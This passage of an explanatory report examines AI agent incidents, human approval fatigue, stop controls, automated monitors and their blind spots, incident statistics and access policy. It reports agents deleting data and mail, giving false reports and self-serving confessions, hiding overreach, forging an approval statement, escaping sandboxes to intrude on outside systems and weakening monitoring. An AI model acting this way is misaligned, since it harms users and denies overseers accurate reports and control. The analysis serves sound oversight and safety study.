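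This works because the user's request specifies in advance what the agent may do, and the agent takes only a yes or no from the emails. If the user instead asks the agent to do whatever an accountant requests in an email, the agent has to take its instructions from the email.

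## Why human approval and monitoring often miss the error

Companies that sell agents usually answer these risks by promising to keep a person in charge. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT an agent mode in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before any consequential action and they could interrupt it at any point. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) questions this promise, drawing on fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests agents. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the agent's abilities, can see what it is doing, have real control over it and act in time.

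Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete the matches. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In such a case, a person could refuse the command, stop the agent while it runs, or restore the branches after discovering the loss.

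### Approving the command

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users to approve commands and file changes. In the case of the branches, the user would have seen a command containing a pattern and had to work out which branches it matched and whether colleagues still needed them. Most prompts are for routine commands that require less thought, so people get used to accepting them and stop reading closely. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue.

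In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published that August, puts the figure at 97%. A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so these rates don't prove that users are careless.

An experiment described in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a model that reviews commands, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

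The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made their performance worse but doesn't fully explain it, since they missed about five in six even near the start. They may have been less careful because they were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making the classifier the default.

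But many users of the real product had turned off some or all prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. About half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules approved any program in a language such as Python, which is close to approving everything.

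Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of them probably just prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. Still, the difference suggests that people consider a proposal more carefully when it covers a whole piece of work.

### From approving to watching

Experienced users approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. New users interrupted it in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

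Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking every step to watching and intervening when necessary. The reasons for interrupting only partly support this view. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Many of these interruptions had nothing to do with preventing damage. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input.

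Agents are harder to monitor when several run at once. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks on them when needed. Passi and Singh write that an agent that usually works correctly can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because its user becomes complacent.

Someone waiting for a signal can press a key within about a quarter of a second, but a person supervising an agent first has to notice a command, read it and realise that it is wrong. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which an observer would have had to look up to recognise the mistake. Even stopping the agent after five seconds might have been too late, because Railway already had the command.

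Long runs are also hard to monitor because nobody can closely follow an agent's commands for 10 hours or more. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the tests in which Claude models entered outside companies' systems took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

### Why "stop" may not stop it

Yue noticed her agent deleting emails from her inbox while it was happening, but three minutes after first asking what it was doing, she was still ordering it to stop. The model receives an order typed into the chat as input, and only when the harness next calls the model.

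*Steering queue*, in OpenClaw's documentation, explains the delay. In the default mode, the harness finishes all the tool calls the model requested in its last reply, then adds any new messages to the prompt and calls the model again. If one of those tool calls moves a thousand emails to the trash, the harness completes it before the model receives the word "stop". In two other modes, new messages wait until the whole run is over. Only a mode called "interrupt" aborts the run. This describes the software as documented in July 2026, and Yue's agent may have worked differently in February.

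Even when the message arrives, the model may not follow it. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the task's limits had much less effect after only a few more turns of work.

OpenClaw also recognises certain phrases as commands to the harness itself. Version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Yue's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and allowed punctuation, as in "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" (OpenClaw, 2026). Yue had used both phrases before they were on the list, so the harness had probably treated them as ordinary conversation. The phrase must still be the entire message. "Please stop" now works, but "please stop deleting my mail" would presumably go to the model.

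A separate stop button avoids this guesswork. Replit's *Message Queue* explains that its agent handles queued messages after the current turn finishes, while the Stop control interrupts the work immediately.

A reliable stop control has to act on the harness rather than rely on the model to comply. It should end running commands, including any that subagents started, and block new tool calls until a person resumes the session. It also has to work remotely, so that nobody has to run to the computer to kill the processes, as Yue did.

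Killing the processes on one computer may not stop an agent that has started a job on another. In that case, the user can cancel the agent's access tokens so that online services refuse further requests.

### False reports and later confessions

Users often learn what an agent has done from the agent's own report, which may be wrong. Replit's agent, for example, falsely told Lemkin that he could not restore his database. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and did something to hide this or avoid detection. In five, its steps could have fooled the user even on closer review.

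No agent in the 44 cases effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But the catalogue can include only incidents that somebody noticed, so it would omit any agent that successfully erased its traces. The known cases still support checking the log of tool calls before believing an agent's summary.

Reading such a log can be a lot of work. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to answer a trivia question about which two birthplaces of US presidents were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. A person reading at a typical speed of 240 words a minute would need about half an hour to check the answer.

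Checking only the result is faster but can miss mistakes in the method. In the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the test. The researchers found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

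After an incident, people often ask the agent why it acted that way. Yue's agent told her she was right to be upset and promised "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The PocketOS agent wrote a long confession. The model produces such replies in the same way as any other text. It has the earlier messages and tool results, or a summary of them, but no separate record of what caused its decision. When a user accuses an agent of breaking a rule, it is likely to apologize whether or not that rule played any part in the decision.

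Anthropic tested how much a model's answers about its situation depend on the question. Its researchers paused the record of the Mythos 5 incident at many points and questioned the model. The model often gave a different kind of answer to "What's going on?" than to "Are you connected to the real internet?" When the researchers described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%.

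When the model admitted some risk, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. An admission and its withdrawal contradict each other, so at least one must misstate what the model believed.

An agent's confession can still help investigators, because it may mention a command or file that they can then confirm in the log. At PocketOS, for example, Railway's records confirmed the deletion. The agent's promise not to do it again is less useful, because an apology doesn't retrain the model and a new session normally starts without any memory of the promise.

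### Automated monitors

An automated monitor doesn't get tired, and it can check every action before the agent takes it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews most tool calls that could do damage. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier that a dangerous action is safe. It leaves out the results because they may contain hostile instructions.

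The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision and tends to block too much. A slower check then reasons about whatever the filter blocked. In figures Anthropic published in March, the filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while both stages together blocked 0.4%.

Interrupting users less often lets more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its user's wishes. The filter alone missed 6.6%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

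The classifier also appears to do better than manual approval in ordinary use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain some of the gap.

Anthropic also ran its monitors, including the auto mode classifier and an offline monitor, on the records of three of its own security incidents. The offline monitor reviews a record after the event, so it can't prevent the action.

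| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | What the offline monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | The incident, but probably only because the model had described the harm |

The offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's stated reasoning that the internet was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. But the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only through that model's reasoning, and flagged nothing in its messages, tool calls or results. A developer therefore has reason to run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it.

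Auto mode did poorly on the internal research model, perhaps because the session looked like an ordinary security exercise, which the classifier is instructed not to block. Mythos 5 often responded to a block by trying something similar. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code asks the user to decide. Anthropic thinks the attack could hardly have continued without the user's knowledge, but the user might still have approved it, since people readily approve prompts.

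Anthropic built newer monitors to detect sandbox escapes, and they reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. This was an easier test than most because the monitors were designed to catch this kind of failure. OpenAI has built a monitor that reviews an agent's whole sequence of actions, which can reveal a problem when each step looks harmless by itself.

Monitoring is also reliable only if the agent can't alter it. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its agents had weakened parts of its internal monitoring during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

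### Where approval works

Human approval is most useful for the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, in a sample of nearly a million calls by its business customers and other developers. At that rate, a job of 1,000 calls would need eight approvals instead of 1,000, and a person could spend several minutes on each. The estimate is rough because a Claude model classified the calls with incomplete information about the systems they affected, which might not have included whether a deleted file had a backup.

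An approval request should describe the consequences in plain terms. "Delete 14 branches from the shared server, including three that colleagues changed this week" is much easier to judge than a command with a pattern in it. The harness should generate this description from the command itself, because the agent's own description may be wrong.

The harness or the online service also has to block the action until approval arrives through a channel the agent can't write to. In one of the inbox experiments, an agent wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted an email. If the mail service had required confirmation from the user's phone, that statement would have had no effect.

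Anthropic argues that rules requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its experiment with the testers supports it. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The engineer who leaves several sessions running makes a similar exception for work that affects other teams. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he turns auto mode off and checks each review himself.

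## How often agents cause harm

Counts of agent failures range from four to several hundred, mostly because organisations count different things. Some collect news stories and social media posts, while others search the logs of their own tests. They can count only failures that somebody noticed, and none can say what share of agents' ordinary actions causes harm.

### Cyera's collection of public reports

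*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), written for Cyera, which sells data security products, is based on 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The records came from incident databases, the security press, safety research and online discussions. The researchers used Claude to clean and sort them, reviewed the results by hand, and kept 344 cases that were relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an autonomous AI system harmed a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

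Halamish and Tokarev divide those 188 cases into 59 cases of weak access controls or bypassed restrictions, 22 leaks and 137 cases of "real-world damage", which add up to 218. Some cases may belong to two categories, but they don't say so. The report's text and bar chart are also inconsistent about the types of damage.

| Type of damage | Cases in the text | Cases in the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion of data or code | 65 | 69 |
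| Disruption of a service | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption, such as invented records | 23 | 29 |
| Financial loss | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

Deletions make up about half of the damage in both versions, so the discrepancy doesn't affect that finding. According to Halamish and Tokarev, almost all the deletions involved a coding agent that could run commands or change a code repository without having to confirm destructive steps.

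Some of the examples are doubtful. In a longer version of the report, Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some data, although Railway had recovered it a month earlier. They include a leak of 3.7 million Sears customer records, which they trace to a publicly accessible database or interface, not to an agent's decision. They also count robotaxis that stopped and stranded passengers as examples of disruption, but robotaxis are a different kind of system from a language model with tools.

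### A search for screenshots on X

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for incidents that users had posted on X (formerly Twitter). They define "scheming" as covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer doesn't share. Their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as an agent openly disobeying an instruction, so most of the cases need not involve a secret plan.

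The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI together with a word for scheming or an alarmed reaction, and contained an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 for the strength of their evidence, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

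About three-quarters of these incidents (516) scored exactly 5, which the scoring guide defines as clear evidence with some weakness, such as a partial transcript, minor behaviour or doubts about credibility. Only the matplotlib agent's attack on Shambaugh scored 8, and no incident scored 9. On 52 test posts, Claude's scores agreed with the human consensus about as well as two human reviewers agreed with each other. But both Claude and the reviewers worked from the posts, and a screenshot can omit the instruction that explains an agent's behaviour.

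Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Growing attention to the subject explains part of this, since the number of posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold over the same period. But the number of incidents per post that passed the filter also rose, by about 2.9-fold.

Growing use of agents could explain the rest. If people ran three times as many agent sessions in the last month as in the first, an unchanged failure rate would produce roughly that increase. The researchers had no usage figures, so they could not check this. They list wider adoption, more capable models, changes in reporting and a greater tendency to misbehave as possible causes. News coverage may also have contributed. The incident with Yue's inbox and the matplotlib dispute both made news in the final month, and people who read about them may have been quicker to post their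 own screenshots.

Cases also rose in Cyera's data, where Halamish and Tokarev found 27 from January to November 2025 and a sharp increase from December. They attribute the increase to companies giving agents more freedom, not to better models. The timing alone can't show which explanation is right, because OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all came out in November 2025 and a new version of Codex followed in December, as Shaffer Shane and colleagues note.

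Bordoloi, a critic writing for the website Sify, objects that *Scheming in the wild* relies on its language instead of its data to make its case. The objection is partly fair, because "scheming" suggests intent, and the researchers concede that poor understanding of instructions could also explain the more severe harms. It matters less to someone who has lost a database, since the loss is the same whether the agent schemed or made a mistake. The paper is also restrained about severity, describing most of the harms as limited, minor or easy to reverse.

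### What testers and developers disclose

METR's catalogue of 44 incidents includes only cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. It excludes honest mistakes, like the one in which Gupta lost his files. METR started the catalogue for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from agents used inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the study.

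METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the task, and the highest covers those that resist an active human investigation or an attempt to shut them down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier, overreach by how hard it would be for a person to do the same thing and deception by how hard it would be to discover. Seven of the incidents involve Opus 4.7 itself, so the grader and the agent were the same model in those cases.

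Of the 44 incidents, 25 combine overreach with deception, but that proportion can't be generalized to all agents because METR selected the cases. Eighteen came from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept those it considered most interesting. Two came from companies that wanted to stay anonymous. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. A developer that published nothing would have no public incidents to include. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or report.

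OpenAI began publishing a list of its agents' misbehaviour after the Hugging Face intrusion. The list had 19 cases by 16 October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that a case can be listed even if it caused no harm and fits no wider pattern, and that OpenAI said the six cases it published in September did not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. Those six came from training and testing, so they are also a poor guide to what customers experience.

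Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June. OpenAI often took months to find or disclose a case, so this doesn't mean that the agents behaved better afterwards. The four cases it added in October all happened in June, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September. More cases from the summer and autumn may still turn up.

OpenAI also decides which incidents to disclose. It did not disclose the takeover of the German wiki, to which its agents had made more than 15,000 edits. The company explained that it considered the episode similar to others it had already shared and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, called the new disclosure process a step in the right direction but noted that it "remains internal and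 voluntary", according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

### Four incidents in 481 million transcripts

Anthropic has come closest to reporting the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. After finding that its first search had missed an incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts from security tests, other evaluations, training and subagents. Software first picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four intrusions into outside systems that were already known and nothing else as severe.

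Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million. The original search found three incidents in about 141,000 security test runs, or one in 47,000. The rate in the wider search is more than 2,500 times lower, although the models were no safer, because that search added a huge number of transcripts in which an intrusion was unlikely or impossible. About 98% of them showed no sign of internet access.

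Neither figure applies to customers, because their everyday use differs too much from these tests. The scan also selected transcripts by signs of internet access, so it would probably have missed an agent that deleted a folder on a local disk.

### Missing and repeated cases

Public counts leave out unreported losses. Halamish and Tokarev of Cyera say that companies are reluctant to disclose leaks and excessive permissions, and sometimes never notice them. Cyera profits if customers believe in a large hidden problem, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues give similar reasons: employees may be bound by confidentiality, and many users don't recognise unusual behaviour. They found only a small fraction of their 698 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

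OpenAI used a model to monitor coding agents inside the company. According to AI News, the model flagged every interaction that employees had reported, as well as others that would probably have gone unnoticed. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, though many of these came from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level.

Public reports undercount agent failures and can make the typical failure look more serious than it is, because a user whose agent deletes a company database is more likely to post about it than one who only has to restore a file from the trash. Sessions in which nothing goes wrong leave no public record.

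Famous cases can be counted more than once. In *Scheming in the wild*, 112 of the 895 posts that passed the scoring were about Yue's inbox, and the researchers correctly merged them into one incident. But they counted five posts about Replit as five incidents, although two described the same deletion of a production database, two described the same wiped codebase, and the fifth was a round-up of several agents' failures. The database deletion was apparently Lemkin's, which happened in July 2025, three months before the study period. A few such errors hardly affect a total of 698, but the researchers manually checked only groups of three or more posts, so they may have missed others.

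The totals can't be added either, because they overlap. Kiro's 13-hour outage appears in both Cyera's collection and *Scheming in the wild*. Cyera also drew on the OECD's incident trackers. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records the entire X study as a single entry, although the study itself counts nearly 700 incidents.

### The missing comparison with people

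People also make mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files, so an agent's error rate means little without a human rate to compare it with. Fortune (2026) reports from an industry survey that human error contributes to 28% of data breaches. But that is the share of breaches that involve human error, and the comparison requires the share of human actions that cause a breach. Even people who rarely made mistakes could contribute to 28% of breaches if they did nearly all the work with the data.

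A fair comparison of agents and people would give both the same tasks and permissions and count the destructive errors per task. It would also have to consider speed, because an agent that errs as often per action as a careful engineer but takes 20 times as many actions a day will cause 20 times as many accidents a day unless something prevents them.

### A small error rate at scale

Suppose that a company's agents take 2,000 actions a day and make one destructive mistake per 10,000 actions, and that each mistake is independent of the others. All three inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements. In 30 days the agents take 60,000 actions and make six destructive mistakes on average. The chance of at least one is:

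1 − 0.9999⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate.

| Assumed rate of destructive mistakes | Average number in 30 days | Chance of at least one in 30 days | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 actions | 6 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 actions | 0.6 | 45% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 actions | 0.06 | 6% | 52% |

At one mistake per 10,000 actions, the company should expect an accident within days, while at one per million it has roughly even odds of going a year without one.

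Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, so 2,000 actions a day would include 16 irreversible ones. If every destructive mistake is irreversible, an agent that makes one such mistake per 10,000 actions gets one in 80 of its irreversible actions wrong. At one mistake per million actions, it gets one in 8,000 wrong.

These figures also assume that mistakes are independent, but they may come in clusters, for instance when an agent misunderstands a folder structure and deletes several folders. If mistakes at the highest rate always came in groups of six, the company would still average six a month, but the chance of at least one in a given month would fall to about 63%.

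A company can't easily find out which row of the table describes its own agents. To be 95% confident that the rate of destructive mistakes is below one in 10,000 actions, it would need about 30,000 actions without one, which takes 15 days at 2,000 actions a day. For a rate below one in a million, it would need about 3 million actions, which takes four years, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then. A user may therefore report that an agent has worked perfectly for a month even though its rate of mistakes would be damaging across a large business.

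If a developer's customers included 10,000 companies using agents at this pace, even the lowest rate in the table, one mistake per million actions, would produce 600 destructive mistakes a month. Cyera found 65 or 69 deletions in nearly three years. Perhaps far fewer companies use agents this heavily, or the true rate is much lower than one in a million, or most losses never become public. The existing counts aren't enough to tell which of these explains the gap.

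### What incident reports would need to include

Ezell and colleagues argue that public databases are a poor basis for explaining agent incidents because reporting is voluntary and usually omits sensitive material, such as the reasoning an agent wrote before it acted. Their model is aviation, where investigators collect detailed data on accidents and near misses and trace each one back through the people and organisations involved. They also reviewed a draft European code of practice that required companies to analyse the root causes of incidents, but European authorities had not yet explained how to do this or what information to use.

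They propose that investigators have three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs**, which record what the agent received, what it wrote and which tool calls it made.
- **System documentation and access**, which cover the model, its training, the system message and the harness, so that investigators can test whether a fault lies there.
- **Information about tools**, including what each tool can do, what permissions it has and whether it was working properly.

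Such records could settle several disputes in the public cases. The log of Yue's agent would contain the summary the harness wrote, so anyone could check whether it included her instruction. A log of the messages Boyd's agent processed could show whether the model chose to write to his contacts or a bug in the harness repeatedly triggered it. At PocketOS, a description of the access token's scope would have been as useful as the agent's account of what it did wrong.

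An agent's logs can contain private mail, passwords and company secrets, so publishing them in full would create new leaks. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish between what a company should put in an incident report and what it should keep and give to investigators on request. Investigators can only request logs that the company still has. OpenAI found some of its cases months after they happened, which it could not have done if it had deleted the logs after a few weeks.

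Better reports would explain why incidents happen, but no one could work out how often they happen unless developers also published how much their agents do. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, a 2025 proposal on the forum LessWrong, suggests that developers search their records of agents' runs for scheming and report the fraction of runs that contain it. Developers could do the same for accidents, for example by publishing how many delete commands their agents issued each month, how many the harness blocked, and how many of them users later reversed or complained about.

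Blocked commands are especially useful because they are near misses, which are more common than losses and do no damage. Many users never complain, so the developer would also need people to check a random sample of completed actions against what the user had asked for. To keep the sample manageable, the developer could sample only deletions, payments and other actions that are hard to undo, which are far less common than searches and file reads.

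## How much access different parties would allow

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often agents cause harm, so people who agree about the incidents can still disagree about how much access to give an agent. Some researchers would rule out the most autonomous agents. Government agencies recommend granting access in small steps. Many users already give agents access to nearly everything they have, and the companies that build the models are trying to make that safer.

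### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues (2025) argue that the risk to people rises as users give up more control. All four worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into 17 months later. The paper divides systems into five levels, shown here with examples from email.

| Level | What the model decides | Example |
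|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The program displays the model's summary of a message |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | The model sorts a message as "invoice" or "other" |
| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | The model searches the mail for a supplier's name |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and when to stop | The model works through the inbox until it has finished |
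| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The model writes its own program to reorganise the mailbox |

Mitchell and colleagues object only to the last level. They think the lower levels offer a better balance of benefits and risks because people keep some control, though the balance depends on the task and on what those people do.

Their argument rests on a review of 14 values. For nine of them, including privacy, safety and security, they find that risk grows with autonomy. For the other five, including efficiency and assistance to the user, benefits and risks both grow. A rising risk doesn't justify a ban if the benefits rise faster, so the argument also depends on the claim that full autonomy has "no clear benefit". That claim is the weakest part of the paper, because the paper never measures the benefits or the harms, and its own analysis has assistance to the user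 increasing at every level of autonomy.

The paper's better reason for limiting agents is that one free to write and run any code could override the controls people use to correct its other mistakes. Even someone who expects great benefits from such an agent should want to keep those controls in case that expectation is wrong. The paper's example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing warning systems. The example strongly supports requiring a human check before an irreversible act, but only weakly supports requiring one before minor actions such as archiving a newsletter.

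It is also unclear which agents the ban would cover. The text defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but the table of levels requires only that the model create and run new code. Coding agents such as Codex do this routinely, often inside a sandbox, so the table's definition would ban tools that many programmers use daily. The text's definition would allow these tools, but OpenAI also meant to confine the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and those agents escaped.

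The levels also measure who controls the program, not what it can access. A multi-step agent with a payment tool can empty a bank account without writing any code, while a fully autonomous agent in a sealed sandbox can damage only the sandbox. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how autonomous an agent is, and that its autonomy need not increase with its capability.

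### Access in steps

The six cybersecurity agencies that advise against broad access also describe how to grant narrower access. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, each agent should have its own identity, and its credentials should expire when its job is done. The system should check the agent's permissions on every request, not just when it starts, and should prevent the agent from changing its own privileges. Organisations should begin with clearly defined, low-risk tasks, widen access as they gain experience and narrow it again after failures.

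The agencies want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when a person must approve an action. They would require approval where an error could do serious harm, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. If an agent asks to delete a log, the request should wait until someone has reviewed it.

The logs should record users' prompts, the agent's tool calls, memory use, reasoning and actions, and any change in its identity or privileges. Agents should not have write access to the logs. The agencies admit that such logs grow large and repetitive, which makes useful information hard to find.

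This advice does not fit well with the agencies' instruction to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, because an organisation that followed the instruction would have little need for special credentials for high-impact actions. Perhaps the agencies expect many organisations to ignore the instruction, or want the controls in place before organisations give agents riskier tasks. They say that "until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature", organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* reports simpler advice for private individuals, who are also told to avoid giving agents decision-making authority.

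The US standards institute NIST concentrates on identity. Its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* criticises the common habit of giving an agent a person's own login, because the service then can't tell which of them acted. It also warns against long-lived access tokens. To limit approval fatigue, it points to "flight plans", in which a user approves a set of intended actions together. NIST published ten principles in October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, people should step in as the stakes rise, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. NIST concedes that current technology does not fully meet every principle.

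OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a top ten of risks for agents in December 2025. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* describes how Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, drew on the list to match risks with remedies. One remedy for stolen or borrowed identities is to give an agent its own time-limited credentials and never let it use a citizen's login. In her assessment, governments' existing systems are strong at confirming who approved an action but weak at confirming that this person is allowed to represent a company. A way to confirm that a particular action is within an agent's authority is still "to be built".

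None of these documents imposes a legal duty on a company. The agencies' guidance makes recommendations and states that it is general material, not legal advice. NIST's principles are a blueprint for a practice guide that has not yet been published, and OWASP has no regulatory power. In October, NIST and two other US agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which agents act without instruction. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes these as voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or test agents, though companies that use agents can apply them too. A company can still make any of this binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

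One criticism of the October practices is that they neglect outsiders. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga points out that the organisations harmed in the 2026 incidents were not training or testing agents at the time. The article recommends that they rely on their own systems' logs and treat an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence. Mitiga sells security services, but the criticism is valid. The gym member who lost a place on the waiting list could not have restricted Andrew's agent, but the gym could have fixed its booking software.

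Caution also has a downside. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to a US government request for information, predicts that without mature security frameworks, agent adoption either "stalls under excessive caution" or continues unchecked until a serious breach forces a correction.

### The case for broad access

People who give agents broad access rarely publish a defence of it. Peter Steinberger comes close when he warns that OpenClaw is unfinished and meant for skilled users, which implies that informed users may take the risks for themselves. But Summer Yue and Chris Boyd were both skilled users of this kind. Their expertise did not prevent the accidents, though it may have helped them limit the damage.

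There is little good evidence for the benefit of broad access. The strongest sign is that users choose it when they could allow less. Many Claude Code users, for example, had turned off some or all permission prompts. This shows that they dislike interruptions, but not how much more work they get done.

Some public services offer more concrete evidence. Eichholtzer's examples include a system in Abu Dhabi that renews disability cards and trade licences before they expire, and one in Ukraine that lets citizens request income certificates through a chat. The Abu Dhabi system acts without waiting for a request, so a disabled person can't lose a card by forgetting to renew it. But because each system does a narrow job, these examples support letting software act by itself, not giving it access to everything.

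People have granted agents more autonomy over time. In February 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases by themselves. By November 2026, according to Biometric Update, agents were submitting government forms and paying the fees. In August 2026, Claude Code stopped asking by default for approval of most actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that by early April the company's own use of autonomous agents had reached a scale that "traditional access and monitoring approaches weren't built for".

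Whether broad access is worth it for a given company depends on the gain from the extra access, the chance of a serious accident and the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that broad access saves a company $50 more per working day than narrow access, or $12,500 over 250 days. If an accident would cost $200,000, broad access pays only while the yearly chance of one stays below:

12,500 / 200,000 = 6.25%

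If separate backups cut the loss to $5,000, the company could have two such accidents a year and still gain more than it lost. For an agent that works on files, good backups can therefore justify more access than a better model would.

A user who counts only their own gains and losses ignores losses to others, such as PocketOS's customers and Scott Shambaugh, and so will grant more access than is good for everyone together.

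### Safer models

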